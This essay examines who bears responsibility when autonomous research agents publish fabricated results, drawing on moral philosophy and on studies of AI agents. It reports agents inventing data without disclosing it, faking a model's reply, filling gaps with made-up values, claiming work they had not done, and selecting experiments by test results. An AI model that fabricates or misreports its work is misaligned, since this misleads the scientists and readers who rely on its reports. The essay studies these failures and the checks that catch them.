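# Responsibility gaps and the problem of many hands in autonomous research agents

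## What it takes for someone to be responsible

A responsibility gap occurs when it seems that someone should be responsible for an outcome, but nobody meets the conditions for responsibility. Philosophers have argued about such gaps since 2004, mostly over machines that learn, because the people who make and use them cannot fully predict what they will do. The older problem of many hands occurs when so many people contribute to an outcome that no single one of them seems responsible for it. Both problems now arise in scientific research. A research agent is an AI system that plans, runs and writes up a study with little human direction, and some research agents have reported data that nobody collected. When a paper based on such data is published, people can reasonably ask who, if anyone, is to blame.

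Part of the difficulty is that writers on responsibility gaps mean different things by "responsible", as *How AI Systems Can Be Blameworthy* points out. Some ask who could deserve punishment, and others ask who owes an explanation. If a paper is full of invented data, perhaps nobody deserves punishment, but several people may still owe an explanation.

### The senses of the word

In the 1960s the philosophers H. L. A. Hart and Joel Feinberg independently tried to list the senses of "responsible". Gardner (2008), in *Hart and Feinberg on Responsibility*, counts four or five in Hart and ten or eleven in Feinberg, and thinks only some of Feinberg's distinctions are philosophically interesting. Five senses matter for research agents.

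Causal responsibility is the simplest kind. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility* (2001), heavy spring rain is responsible for lush vegetation, but nobody blames the rain. People can also cause things without being to blame. The entry that later replaced that one, also titled *Moral Responsibility*, describes someone who flips a switch and sets off an explosion they had no reason to expect. They caused the explosion, but whether they are to blame for it is a separate question.

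Role responsibility is the set of duties that come with a position. A judge, for example, has a duty to instruct the jury before it deliberates. That duty exists even before the trial opens, when the judge has caused nothing and no one has a complaint.

Accountability is the duty to explain what one did, and liability is the duty to repair the harm or pay for it (in law, also to accept a sanction). Suppose someone suddenly slaps the person they are talking to. The victim may ask why, and the slapper owes an answer. Van de Poel and Sand argue in *Responsibility beyond Control* (2023) that this accountability requires only a reasonable suspicion that the person was in control. If the slapper turns out to have a condition that causes sudden seizures, blame would be out of place, but it was still proper to ask. If the slap caused an injury, the slapper ought to help or call a doctor once the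 seizure has passed. This liability requires control over the repair, but not over the slap. Not everyone accepts that someone can be liable for harm they couldn't control. Van de Poel and Sand contrast Hart, who tied moral liability to blame, with the jurist Tony Honoré, for whom causing the harm can sometimes be enough.

Culpability, or blameworthiness, means that blame would be fitting, whether or not anyone blames the person. Someone can be culpable without being liable. For example, a driver who races through a red light at an empty crossing is culpable for doing so but owes nobody damages.

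Most of the philosophical literature is about culpability. Gardner, following the philosopher J. R. Lucas, thinks this emphasis is a mistake because people who ask who is responsible often just want someone to tell them why something happened. For Gardner, the basic kind of responsibility is the ability to answer for oneself, by giving either a justification (it was the right thing to do) or an excuse (it wasn't, but there was good reason to be so frightened or confused). A man who is shoved into a bystander can explain his fall only by its physical cause, as he would explain a fridge falling over.

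The senses also differ in timing. Accountability, culpability and liability concern something that has already happened, while role responsibility is mostly forward-looking, concerning something the person is supposed to bring about or prevent. Van de Poel and Sand take their account of forward-looking responsibility from the political theorist Robert Goodin, who described it as "seeing to it" that something happens. The responsible person makes sure that some process will produce the result, checks from time to time that the process is still working, and steps in when it is not. They need not do the work personally. A person can therefore fulfil a forward-looking responsibility and still get a bad outcome, as when a swimmer drowns although an alert lifeguard did everything possible. A lifeguard who sleeps through a quiet afternoon has neglected their duty even if nobody drowns.

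### The conditions of culpability

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy credits Aristotle with what seems to have been the first theory of when praise and blame are appropriate. In the *Nicomachean Ethics*, written in the fourth century BC, he ties both to voluntary action. An act is voluntary if it originates in the person and the person is aware of the particular circumstances. Compulsion rules out the first condition, as when the wind carries someone off. Ignorance rules out the second, as when a man who only wants to show how a catapult works sets it off. Aristotle also implicitly requires that the person be able to choose, which takes deliberation. He thinks children and animals act voluntarily but do not choose, so they are not open to praise or blame.

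Two of Aristotle's limits on ignorance as an excuse matter when somebody publishes false data in good faith. First, the ignorance must be of particulars, such as what a thing is or what it will do, rather than of how one ought to behave. Second, even ignorance of particulars is no excuse when it is the person's own fault. Lawmakers of the time doubled the penalty for drunken offenders, who could have avoided getting drunk, and Aristotle applies the same reasoning to people who fail to know something through carelessness, since they could have taken care.

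Later writers have kept the structure and argued about how to count. Hart's version, as Lacey (2015), in *Responsibility without consciousness*, summarises it, has two parts: the capacity to grasp the considerations that bear on one's action, and the capacity to direct one's own behaviour. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* (2018) likewise gives two conditions, control and knowledge. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* (2012) gives three, because it lists a causal connection to the outcome separately from knowledge and the freedom to act. These shorter lists take for granted that the candidate is the sort of being one can blame, and that something blameworthy took place. With those assumptions written out, there are five conditions:

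1. Moral agency: the candidate can understand and respond to reasons, including moral ones.
2. Causal contribution: something the candidate did or failed to do helped to bring about the outcome.
3. Control: the candidate could have influenced or prevented the outcome.
4. Knowledge: the candidate knew, or should have known, what might happen.
5. Wrongdoing: the candidate's conduct was wrong, or at least fell short of what they owed to others.

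Most of the difficulty comes from the control and knowledge conditions. Van de Poel and Sand adopt a distinction from the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza between regulative control, which is the power to have acted otherwise, and guidance control, which is weaker and requires only that the act came from the person's own decision-making, working in a way that responds to reasons. Van de Poel and Sand think guidance control is enough for culpability. Culpability for an outcome, as opposed to an act, also requires that the outcome depend in the right way on what the person did, though what counts as the right way is unsettled. On Fischer and Ravizza's account, a person is to blame for an outcome only if they could have expected that it might follow, so the control condition also includes a knowledge requirement.

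*Responsibility Gaps and Retributive Dispositions* gives an example of how the two work together. A wheel comes off a moving car, and the car causes some damage. The driver has no control at the moment of the accident, so whether she is to blame depends on whether she took care beforehand. She is blameless if she was driving responsibly, had the car checked regularly and could not have foreseen the failure.

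The encyclopedia's entry on the epistemic condition illustrates the knowledge requirement with the example of John, who works at a fitness centre and presses a wall button that he takes for a light switch. The button starts a treadmill on which Mary is standing, and she falls and breaks an arm. John did not know that the button would start the treadmill, which seems to excuse him. But if he had thrown away the instruction booklet unread, or ignored a sign above the button warning that it starts the treadmill, most philosophers would say that his ignorance is itself culpable and does not excuse him, at least not completely.

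Two disputes about John will matter later. The first is about how specific his foresight has to be. Some philosophers think that, to be responsible, John must have believed this kind of injury could follow, while others think it is enough that he believed somebody might get hurt. The usual standard, reasonable foreseeability, depends only on what he could have been expected to foresee. The second dispute is about the booklet. Those the encyclopedia calls volitionists would excuse John unless he knew, when he threw it away, that he was wrongly keeping himself ignorant, or unless he had knowingly done wrong earlier. If they are right, carelessness excuses people far more often than most of us suppose.

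### Research agents and the people around them

A research agent performs most of the steps that a human research team would. *Towards end-to-end automation of AI research* (Lu, Lu et al., 2026) describes The AI Scientist, an agent that comes up with research ideas, writes code, runs experiments, analyses and plots the data, writes the manuscript and performs its own peer review. The person who wants the research supplies a prompt, a written description of the task. *The More You Automate, the Less You See* (Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah, 2025) notes that the prompt may include the research question, the hypothesis, the criteria for success or the datasets, and that the system generates a complete piece of research from it.

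Most of these systems run the same simple loop. A large language model, the kind of AI that powers chatbots, works out the next step in words. Other software carries out that step, for instance by opening a file or running a program, and returns the result to the model, which then works out the following step. In the minimal agent that Yang, Liu and Xu (2026) built for *SciIntegrity-Bench*, a test of research integrity, the loop ends when the model issues either "done", meaning that the task is complete, or "quit", meaning that the agent acknowledges it cannot do the task.

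How much of this a human sees varies by product. Luo and colleagues describe two systems, Carl and Zochi, in which human experts must verify the output at three checkpoints before work continues. By contrast, Yang and colleagues report that FARS, an automated system, finished 100 papers in 228 hours with no human intervention, at an average cost of $1,040 each. In *Autonomous artificial intelligence, scientific research, and human values*, Resnik, Hosseini and Hauswald (2026) place today's research agents between tools and independent investigators, because they act with partial autonomy and humans are still supposed to oversee them.

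Four human parties are involved in a research agent's work. The model developer trains the underlying language model. The system builder turns that model into a research agent by writing the loop, choosing the tools and drafting the standing instructions that apply to every task. The deploying institution, such as a university or a drug company, provides the agent to its researchers and sets any rules for its use. The supervising scientist sets the particular task, supplies the data and publishes the result. One company can have two of these roles, and any party may consist of several hundred people.

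### The empty data file

Suppose that a supervising scientist exports a table of measurements from a laboratory database and the export fails. The file that comes out has its column headings and no rows beneath them. The scientist gives the file to a research agent and asks for an analysis. The agent generates data to fill the columns, finds a statistically significant effect in them and drafts a paper that presents the effect as a finding from the laboratory's measurements. The scientist publishes the paper. (The story is barely fictional: given a file with nine headings and no rows, one model that Yang and colleagues tested reported having loaded 2,400 rows.)

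The agent is causally closest to the false finding because it produced the numbers. In Resnik and colleagues' view, it fails the first condition for responsibility because AI has no moral agency. Research ethics separates honest mistakes from deliberate or reckless ones, and they draw the awkward consequence that if a machine cannot form intentions or be reckless, all its errors could pass as honest mistakes.

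The supervising scientist is a moral agent, contributed twice (by supplying the file and by publishing), and had control, since opening the file would have shown that it was empty. The scientist is also accountable from the day a reader asks where the data came from. Culpability depends on details the story leaves out, such as whether the scientist looked at the file or the agent's code, and whether the scientist had any warning, comparable to the sign above John's button, that research agents sometimes invent data. A scientist who knew and published anyway did wrong, which leaves no responsibility gap. If the scientist did not know, the wrong would have to lie in not checking, and that depends on how much a scientist is obliged to check work that was delegated to save effort.

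The deploying institution never saw the file, but it had some influence over what happened because it could have required a check of the raw data before publication, trained its staff, or declined to provide the agent. It is less clear what the institution should have known about this product, and whether an institution can be a moral agent itself or only through the officials who approved the purchase.

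The system builder had a different kind of control. The builder took no part in this run, but could have written a few lines of code to halt the agent whenever a data file has no rows. Failed exports are common enough that a builder might expect one eventually. It is unclear whether leaving out the check counts as wrongdoing or is the kind of omission found in all software.

The model developer is the party furthest removed from the false finding. The way it trained the model shaped how the model behaves when data are missing, and without that behaviour there would have been no false finding. Yet the developer may never have heard of this research agent, let alone the laboratory or its database. It may well have known that its model sometimes makes things up to fill gaps. Whether such general knowledge is enough to make it responsible depends on the dispute over Mary's broken arm, and on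 whether a person must foresee this kind of harm or only that someone might be harmed in some way.

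## How a research agent comes to report fabricated results

In the story of the empty data file, nobody told the agent to invent measurements, but several people had made choices that led it to do so. They had decided how to train the model, what to put in the agent's standing instructions, and what to ask it for. Other choices, about what to check, allowed the numbers to be published. Researchers have now varied many of these choices one at a time, so we can trace a fabricated result from its origin to the published paper and see who could have stopped it.

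### When the data are missing

SciIntegrity-Bench, which Yang and colleagues released in May 2026, consists of 33 tasks that nobody can complete honestly, three for each of 11 kinds of trap. In one task, the agent must rank machines for maintenance, but the file of sensor readings is empty. In another, it must analyse interviews using a particular commercial language model, but has no access key for it. The right response is to stop and explain the problem. Yang and colleagues tested seven language models on every task, using the same minimal agent, and graded the 231 runs by hand against checklists they had written beforehand.

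They counted the 36 runs that involved misconduct (15.6%) as outright failures. Their headline figure of 34.2% also includes 43 runs that were methodologically poor but not dishonest. Since every task was a trap, neither figure estimates how often agents fabricate in ordinary research.

The failures were concentrated in certain kinds of task. Agents failed outright in a third of the runs with missing data and a third of the runs with a requirement they could not meet, such as the missing access key. In the access-key task, one agent wrote a fake reply from the required model, complete with a message ID, and analysed the interviews as though the call had gone through. Another agent was asked to turn an incomplete notebook on making copper nanoparticles into a laboratory procedure. It filled passages marked as not fully written with specific values, including a centrifuge speed of 4,000 rpm,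 and attributed them to the literature. No agent peeked at test data or reported only the flattering metrics. Yang and colleagues suspect that models have learned the well-known rules of data science but not the habit of stopping when evidence is missing.

The model developer's influence shows in the differences between models. All seven models were tested with the same agent, tasks and instructions, yet Claude 4.6 Sonnet failed outright on 1 of 33 tasks and Kimi 2.5 Pro on 12. Most of that spread presumably comes from training. To explain what in the training matters, Yang and colleagues point out that a language model will generate plausible text to fill almost any gap, and that developers who train on human ratings tend to reward carrying on over refusing. This explanation is plausible, but they did not test it by training a model differently. The comparison between models is also rough,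 with only three tasks per trap and no measure of how well the graders (the researchers themselves) agreed with one another.

### The instruction never to stop

The system builder writes the standing instructions, and Yang and colleagues ran an experiment on these. In their original instructions, they told the agent that no human was available to answer questions, forbade it to stop because of errors, missing data or uncertainty, and required every reply to include an action until the report was finished. A builder can have an innocent reason for writing such instructions. In agents of this type, a reply that contains only text ends the session, so an agent that pauses to write out its reasoning may quit halfway through a feasible task.

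Yang and colleagues ran each model on each of the three missing-data tasks three times with these instructions and three times with the pressure to finish removed, for a total of 63 runs in each condition.

| Outcome | With pressure to finish | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic data, not disclosed | 13 runs (20.6%) | 2 runs (3.2%) |
| Synthetic data, disclosed | 23 runs (36.5%) | 33 runs (52.4%) |
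| No synthetic data | 27 runs (42.9%) | 28 runs (44.4%) |

Removing the pressure hardly changed how often the agents made up data (36 runs before, 35 after), but it did change how often they disclosed it. Only the undisclosed cases count as fabrication here, because simulated numbers presented as simulated are not reported as real. However, three of the 33 disclosed runs in the right-hand column disclosed the substitution only partially. Yang and colleagues also found reports that mentioned a limitation in its own section but left the tables and recommendations unchanged, so a hurried reader could still come away with a false finding.

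The evidence does not clearly show that the developer controls whether the agent invents data and the builder controls whether it discloses this. Yang and colleagues write that all seven models synthesised data, but their run-by-run tables record no synthesis by GPT-5.2 in any of its 18 runs. Their main results, however, attribute one such failure to it. If the tables are right, at least one developer had already trained a model that usually did not invent data, which makes it harder for other developers to argue that nothing could be done.

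One honest report from an agent is a poor basis for trusting the next. In the same tables, Claude 4.6 Sonnet, given the empty sensor file under pressure, made up data in all three runs and disclosed this in one. The setup was identical each time, and Yang and colleagues had chosen the setting that makes a model's output as repeatable as possible.

A builder who has seen an agent invent data can also guard against it in code, whatever the model tends to do. *From FAIR to AWARE* (2026) describes an Earth-science system whose agents, after a download failed, used a random-number generator to fill variables named as if they held the output of a scientific model. The builders also found made-up climate averages and lookup tables that cited real datasets as their source. They responded by banning synthetic substitutes outright. A tool that cannot reach its real source must now return an explicit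 failure that names the missing piece, and an automatic check of the agent's code flags the random-number pattern as a reason to halt. The check has already been triggered in practice. The builder in the empty-file story left out a similar check.

A comparison in *YouRA* (2026) also suggests that design matters. YouRA is a research agent built to keep its evidence traceable. Across three Claude models, two automated analysers both classified 27 of its 30 papers as using real data, compared with 17 of 30 for The AI Scientist v2 and 11 of 30 for a system called MLR-Agent. YouRA's builders made this comparison themselves, and a paper can use synthetic data openly and properly, so the counts are not fabrication rates. Still, a deploying institution chooses between products like these, and its choice seems to affect how often its researchers will receive papers with no real data.

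### What the scientist asks for

The supervising scientist's part begins with the request. There is good experimental evidence that the way people delegate to a machine affects how much dishonesty they ask for, though none of the experiments studied scientists. In *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025) paid people to report die rolls. Each participant saw ten rolls on a screen and earned one cent for each point they reported, so they could earn more by reporting higher numbers than they saw.

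In the first experiment, 597 participants were split at random into four groups. One group reported the rolls themselves, and about 95% were honest. The other three delegated the reporting to a simple program, in different ways:

- Some wrote explicit rules, stating for each possible roll what the program should report. About 75% asked for honest reports.
- Some picked one of three sets of examples to train the program on, showing honest reporting, occasional cheating or constant sixes. About 50% picked the honest set.
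- Some set a dial that ran from "maximize accuracy" to "maximize profit". Only about 15% chose full accuracy.

In a second experiment 801 people could choose whether to delegate at all. Roughly half did, and their results were nearly identical.

Köbis and colleagues explain the pattern by suggesting that people find it morally harder to ask for cheating explicitly. Turning a dial toward profit can earn the same money as writing the rule "if the roll is 2, report 6", but it doesn't require anyone to spell out the lie. The 15% figure partly reflects strict scoring, because anyone who set the dial even one notch away from full accuracy counted as a partial cheat. But the main differences remained when Köbis and colleagues compared the size of the reported rolls instead.

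Scientists instruct research agents in words, and the results for written instructions are less alarming. When 390 participants wrote instructions in ordinary language, about a quarter of the instructions, by the writers' own account, asked for some cheating, which is close to the figure for explicit rules. Participants did not clearly ask machines for more cheating than they asked of human assistants, so typing a prompt does not in itself seem to make people dishonest. A prompt that names the desired result but leaves the method open, such as a request to find a significant effect in some data, is more like the dial. This is an extrapolation that Köbis and colleagues did not test.

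In experiments using a die-roll task and a task about declaring income for tax, human assistants carried out only around 25% to 40% of requests for full cheating, even though they earned more if they complied. Language models carried out around 60% to 95%. A research assistant who balks at a dubious request is an informal safeguard, and a scientist who replaces the assistant with an agent may lose it without noticing. However, the models tested (GPT-4, GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet) are now obsolete.

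*Why Do LLMs Help with Scientific Misconduct Requests* (Meguimtsop and Acuna, 2026) tested eight somewhat newer models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on 1,080 requests for help with research misconduct, worded more or less openly. The models classified 91% of the most covertly worded requests as misconduct when asked to judge them, but refused only about a third when simply given the same requests. Changing an instruction to write something into a question about whether it would be acceptable raised refusals from 52% to 88%. System builders can get a similar improvement by adding a reminder of research ethics to the standing instructions, which raised refusals from 58% to 86% and wrongful refusals of legitimate requests only from 2% to 4%. These were single exchanges, though, and a reminder might have less effect many hours into an autonomous run.

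None of this applies to the scientist in the empty-file story, who asked for an ordinary analysis and thought the file contained data. The request contained nothing for a model to refuse.

### What happens during the run

An agent can also misreport its work when it has all the data. Luo and colleagues, whose study appeared in its final form in *PNAS* in October 2026, examined two freely available systems, Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2. They wanted a research problem that could not have been in any model's training data, so they invented one. In their symbolic pattern task, each example is a row of coloured shapes, and a hidden rule labels the row "accept" or "reject". A rule might require exactly three triangles, a red fourth symbol, an even number of squares, and a triangle somewhere before the first circle. The agent must develop a method that learns to classify the rows, test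 it and write a paper about it. Because the researchers controlled the rules, the data and the difficulty, they could set four separate tests for bad practice.

The first test measured whether the systems favored easy problems. They had to pick 4 of 20 datasets, which ranged from easy to very hard and had meaningless five-letter names. In Luo and colleagues' run-by-run results, 82.4% of Agent Laboratory's selections were the first four on the list. The AI Scientist v2 chose fairly evenly until the researchers showed it the best previous score on each dataset, which was higher for the easier ones. The share of its choices from the easiest tier then rose from 18.0% to 47.1%.

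The second test checked whether the system cheated by using the test data. In machine learning, researchers fit a method on training data, tune it on validation data and then measure it once on test data that it has not seen. Luo and colleagues secretly mislabeled 20% or 30% of the test examples. A method developed without the test labels should then score no higher than about 80% or 70%, and a much higher score would suggest that the system had used those labels. The team found no clear case of this in 40 runs.

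In seven of the 40 runs, the system replaced the supplied data with data it had made or used only part of the supplied data. Agent Laboratory did this twice and disclosed it in neither paper. In one of those runs, it created a synthetic dataset and logged the reason as speeding up training or prototyping. The AI Scientist v2 did it five times and did not always disclose it in the resulting papers. In three of those runs, it reported a test accuracy of 100% on problems where the best possible honest score was 80% or 70%.

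Luo and colleagues call both practices "dataset fabrication", but using an undisclosed subset of real data is a misreported method, while passing off synthetic data as the supplied data is fabrication. Making a small artificial dataset to see whether code runs, the reason recorded in the log, is normal practice among programmers. The trouble came when the system carried the prototype's result through to the paper without checking where the data had come from. Adding such a check would have been the system builder's job.

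In the third test, Luo and colleagues offered two equally good measures of success, one giving more weight to rows with many different shapes and the other to rows with many different colours. They then mislabelled test examples to make one measure look better, and checked whether the systems would report only that one. Agent Laboratory's choice followed the order of the prompt. When the shape measure came first, it reported only that measure in all 20 runs, including those where the colour measure looked better. The AI Scientist v2 often reported both, but in many runs it reported neither and used a measure nobody had asked for. Luo and colleagues concluded that the systems were erratic and found no clear evidence of deliberate manipulation.

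The fourth test produced the clearest evidence of a design fault. Both systems run several experiments, then use a language model to score them and select one to take forward. For each of 20 projects, the researchers ranked five candidate experiments from best to worst on training and validation results. In the normal condition, the test results followed the same order. In the altered condition, they reversed the test results and changed nothing else. A selection step that ignored test results, as it should, would have made the same choices in both conditions.

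Agent Laboratory selected the top candidate in 78.5% of normal trials and 43.5% of altered ones. With The AI Scientist v2, according to the earlier version of the study, the top candidate's share fell from 82.0% to 31.5%, and the worst candidate's rose from 0% to 49%. This happened because the builders of both systems gave the scoring model the test results. The effect is the same as when a researcher tries many analyses and publishes the one that happened to work. Every number in the resulting paper may be real, so this is not fabrication, but the paper overstates how well the method works. It required no bad intent, and the scientist using the system would not know about it without reading the builder's code.

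### From the agent's files to the paper

The models in these experiments have since been superseded. More recently, *Into the Unknown* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested nine agents that were at the frontier in August 2026. Researchers, nearly all connected with US national laboratories, each suggested a follow-up to one of their own papers, in fields such as plasma physics and quantum computing. Each agent received the original paper with its code and data, as much time as it needed, and a list of requirements, including that every number in its own paper match an entry in the logs. Of the 135 papers the agents produced, 114 failed the integrity check.

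GPT-6 Astra passed on 11 of its 15 papers, GPT-5.6 Sol on 6 and Claude Opus 5.5 on 4. The other six agents never passed. A single violation failed a paper, but those six still scored zero when Lee and colleagues lowered the passing threshold to 90% of the requirements. In 90 papers the text did not match the code, in 85 some numbers contradicted the recorded evidence, and 68 claimed work the agent had not done. Only two presented hard-coded values as if the agent had computed them.

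Some false claims of completed work come from mostly innocent mistakes. In one case, Claude Fable 5 planned a set of experiments but left four of them out of the program that launched the runs. It then wrote a second program to check that every experiment had finished, but copied the incomplete list from the first. The check returned "41/41", and no later review caught the omission. A human team can make the same mistake, though someone on the team would usually remember the plan.

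Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond fabrication*, examined the kinds of errors in the same 135 papers by tracing a sample of reported numbers to the agents' files by hand. Of 211 numbers presented as results, 158 had the right source. Another 47 appeared in the files but belonged to a different experiment, model or statistic. One reported multiplier of 1.57, for example, matched only a line recording that a step had taken 1.57 seconds. The remaining six had no source that the researchers could find, but they were not necessarily invented, because an agent may compute a value and not save it. After adjusting for how they drew the sample, the researchers estimate that about four in five unsupported numbers are real values reported in the wrong place.

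These results are compatible with those in SciIntegrity-Bench, though they look different. Lee and colleagues gave their agents working code, real data and unlimited time, so the agents seldom needed to invent anything, whereas Yang and colleagues gave theirs an impossible task. Agents seem to invent results mainly when data are missing, and to produce muddled reports even when they have the data. An older evaluation fits this pattern. Joeran Beel and colleagues tested the original AI Scientist in 2025, and *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* (2026) reports that 5 of the system's 12 experiments failed to run properly and 4 of the 7 resulting manuscripts contained wrong or hallucinated numbers.

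The best agents have improved, but it is uncertain by how much. Lee and colleagues used GPT-6 Astra to grade the papers, including its own. When Alfaqeeh and colleagues had Claude Opus 5.5 regrade 30 of them, it passed 12, while GPT-6 Astra had passed 6. Both graders ranked the companies in the same order, which is evidence against simple favouritism, but 30 papers are too few to settle the question. Lee and colleagues also did not include an empty file, so their results do not show whether an agent that reports its work accurately when it has data will stop when it has none.

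### What someone could have noticed

The supervising scientist and the journal's reviewers can read the manuscript before a fabricated result is published. Luo and colleagues tested how much that helps by having a language model audit research projects for five problems: the four they had tested for, plus undisclosed changes to the data. Half of the projects had the problem in question. The auditor's accuracy was 53.7% when it received only the manuscript and 81.5% when it also received the agent's logs and code.

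These figures do not mean that the auditor found 53.7% or 81.5% of the flawed projects. Accuracy is the share of all verdicts that are correct, and a verdict can be correct because the auditor flagged a flawed project or because it cleared a sound one. The detection rate concerns only the flawed projects. When half the projects are flawed, the relation is

accuracy = ½ × (share of flawed projects flagged + share of sound projects cleared).

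An auditor that clears every project and one that flags every project are both 50% accurate, but the first detects no problems, while the second detects them all and accuses every honest author. In the earlier version of the study, when the auditor looked for selection by test results using only the manuscript, it caught 32% of the flawed projects and cleared 75% of the sound ones. Its accuracy, the average of those two rates, was 53.5%, even though it missed 68% of the flawed projects.

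For the final version, Luo and colleagues also give an F1 score, which combines the share of flawed projects caught with the share of alarms that are correct. It was 0.42 for the manuscript alone and 0.81 with logs and code. Treating all five problems as one pool, one can estimate from these figures that the auditor caught roughly a third of the flawed projects from the manuscript alone and wrongly flagged about a quarter of the sound ones. With logs and code, it caught nearly 80% and wrongly flagged about 16%.

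Even the better auditor's alarms would be less reliable in daily use, where presumably fewer than half of all projects have any given flaw. If 100 projects in 1,000 had a particular flaw, the auditor would catch about 79 of them and wrongly flag about 144 of the other 900, so most of its alarms would be false. The test was also somewhat artificial, because Luo and colleagues planted some of the flaws themselves, including every case of leaked test data and metric misuse, and gave the auditor written rules for each kind of flaw. The experiment does show that much of the evidence is in the logs and code, and that a polished manuscript conceals it.

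Other researchers have also found limits to automatic checking. Yang and colleagues used language models to grade their runs against a checklist for each task, but could not get above 85% accuracy even when the models had the full record. *FARS* (2026), which describes an automated research system, states that current automated reviewers are not designed to detect fabricated content. The FARS team recruited human experts and also audited the underlying files.

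Sometimes the manuscript alone is enough to raise suspicion. A scientist who gave The AI Scientist v2 a problem with a best known score of 80%, and received a paper reporting 100%, had good reason to ask how. But in the empty-file story, the invented data showed an effect that was significant but not remarkable. The scientist would have found the script that generated the measurements by checking the record of the run (whether failing to check makes the scientist culpable is a separate question). A deploying institution can require that check only if it has chosen a product that keeps such records.

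The person checking the paper also has to know what to look for. Alfaqeeh and colleagues found that simply searching the agent's files for each number in the paper accepts 87% to 95% of the unsupported numbers, because most of them do occur somewhere in the files. They built a stricter checker that also compares the words around a number in the paper with the labels in the file. Human readers agreed with 92% of its certifications, but it certified only about a quarter of all results, and most of the numbers it left uncertified turned out to be fine.

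Neither method would have caught the invented measurements. The agent actually computed its significant effect from data it had saved in its own files, so every number in the paper would have matched its source. To discover the problem, someone had to trace the data back one step further, to the file the scientist had supplied, and see that it had no rows.

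## The argument that learning systems leave no one culpable

Everyone in the empty-file story could say in their defence that nobody could have known the agent would do that. In *The responsibility gap* (2004), Andreas Matthias turned this defence into a general argument about machines that learn. He wrote about elevators and robot pets, but his argument has shaped the debate ever since.

Matthias begins with ordinary machines, where the operating manual determines who is responsible. By describing what the machine will do, the manual transfers control from the manufacturer to the operator. For simple objects, common knowledge serves the same purpose. Everyone knows how candles behave, so someone who burns down their house with one is responsible for the fire. The manufacturer is responsible if the candle explodes, because candles are not supposed to do that.

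Nobody can write such a manual for a machine that changes its own behaviour. Matthias imagines a vehicle on Mars that films the ground it crosses, records how hard each stretch was, and uses these records to choose its route. It drives into a hole, though the operator on Earth gave no command to go there. The programmer can say that the learning method was sound and that the bad decision came from what the vehicle had learned on Mars. In another example, an elevator that adapts to a building's traffic leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, causing her to miss an important meeting. The manufacturer may be able to prove that waiting times will eventually approach the best possible average, but could not have predicted this wait.

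The argument can be set out as four premises and a conclusion:

1. A person is culpable for what a machine does only if they had enough control over it, and control requires knowing how the machine will behave.
2. A learning machine follows rules that it has acquired from examples or experience, so its maker cannot predict or control what it will do in a particular situation.
3. Its operator cannot do so either, because no manual describes its behaviour in advance and nobody can supervise it closely enough while it runs.
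4. Nobody else has more control than the maker and the operator.
5. Therefore, when such a machine causes harm, there are cases in which nobody deserves the blame.

Matthias does not state premise 4, but the conclusion depends on it. He thinks that giving up learning machines is unrealistic, so society has to deal with the gap through its moral practice and laws. *From coder to creator* (Matthias 2009) later proposed five criteria for a purely legal kind of responsibility as one way to do so.

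### How makers lose control

Matthias describes a series of programming techniques, each of which takes away some of the builder's control over the system.

| Kind of system | What the maker still controls | What the maker has lost |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary program | Every instruction, which the maker can inspect and correct | Nothing |
| Expert system, which draws conclusions from written facts and rules | The facts and rules, which people can read and correct | The order in which the program applies them |
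| Neural network, which learns from examples | The network's structure and the examples | Any readable list of what it has learned; the maker can only test how it behaves |
| Reinforcement learning, which proceeds by trial and error during use | The network's structure | A finished product to test, because the system keeps changing and must make errors to learn |
| Genetic algorithm, which breeds solutions from random candidates | The symbols that make up a solution, and their meaning | The design of the solution |
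| Genetic programming, which breeds whole programs | Very little | The program itself, which the machine writes |
| Autonomous agent, which may use any of these techniques | Depends on the technique | The chance to watch and step in; the maker may hear of a fault much later |

A research agent combines several of these, though its makers and users have more control than that suggests. Its language model is a neural network, so the model developer cannot simply read what it has learned. The agent also writes its own analysis code and works out of its builder's sight. But the developer normally fixes the model before releasing it, and so can test the same model that scientists will use, even if the output varies from run to run. The agent's code is also ordinary code, and in the empty-file story, anyone who opened the script that generated the measurements could have seen what it did.

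Premise 3, that operators cannot supervise the machine, also fits research agents badly. Matthias says supervision fails when the machine has information that the operator lacks, when it works too fast, or when supervision would cost too much. One of his examples is a system that diagnoses lung cancer in rural areas with no senior pathologist. He points out that nobody would need the machine if a pathologist were available to check every diagnosis. The supervising scientist is an expert and can take as long as they like before publishing. Matthias's third reason does apply to full supervision, since a scientist who repeats all of the agent's work saves no effort, but checking whether a file has any rows takes only seconds. The laboratory could also have used ordinary statistics software instead of the agent, whereas Matthias has in mind tasks that simpler machines cannot do.

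His argument is therefore much stronger for the developer and the builder than for the scientist, who could have prevented the false finding without predicting anything about the agent.

### Who could stand trial

Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, applies similar reasoning to weapons that choose their own targets. He imagines a robot aircraft that bombs a column of soldiers who have laid down their weapons and are trying to surrender. The bombing is not a targeting error, and the aircraft may have calculated that guarding prisoners would take too many resources. A human pilot who did this would face a war crimes charge, so Sparrow asks who should be tried when a robot does it, and rules out each candidate.

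The programmers are to blame if they were negligent. But they may have warned the buyers that the weapon could attack the wrong targets, and Sparrow thinks responsibility then passes to whoever sends it into battle anyway. More importantly, an autonomous weapon can make choices that its programmers neither predicted nor encouraged. Sparrow compares blaming the programmers for those choices to blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home.

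The commanding officer seems a better candidate. An officer who fires long-range artillery accepts the risk that some shells will land in the wrong place, and is responsible if they do. Sparrow agrees that the same is true of existing weapons. But if a future weapon really chooses its own targets, the officer's orders influence what it does without determining it, and at some point it becomes unfair to blame the officer for its choice.

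That leaves the machine. For Sparrow, to hold someone morally responsible is to treat them as a fit target for blame and punishment, and only those who can suffer can be punished. We could dock a robot's wages, lock it up or destroy it, but none of this would be punishment unless the robot suffered in a way that could move us to sympathy or remorse. A robot that did suffer in that way would be a moral person, so sending it to war would no longer spare anyone from danger. In *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots*, Cogley calls this the "no appropriate subject of punishment" objection and credits Sparrow with its fullest version. Someone could reject Sparrow's link between blame and punishment and hold that blame can be fitting even where punishment is impossible, but a research agent would still have to be a moral agent to be culpable.

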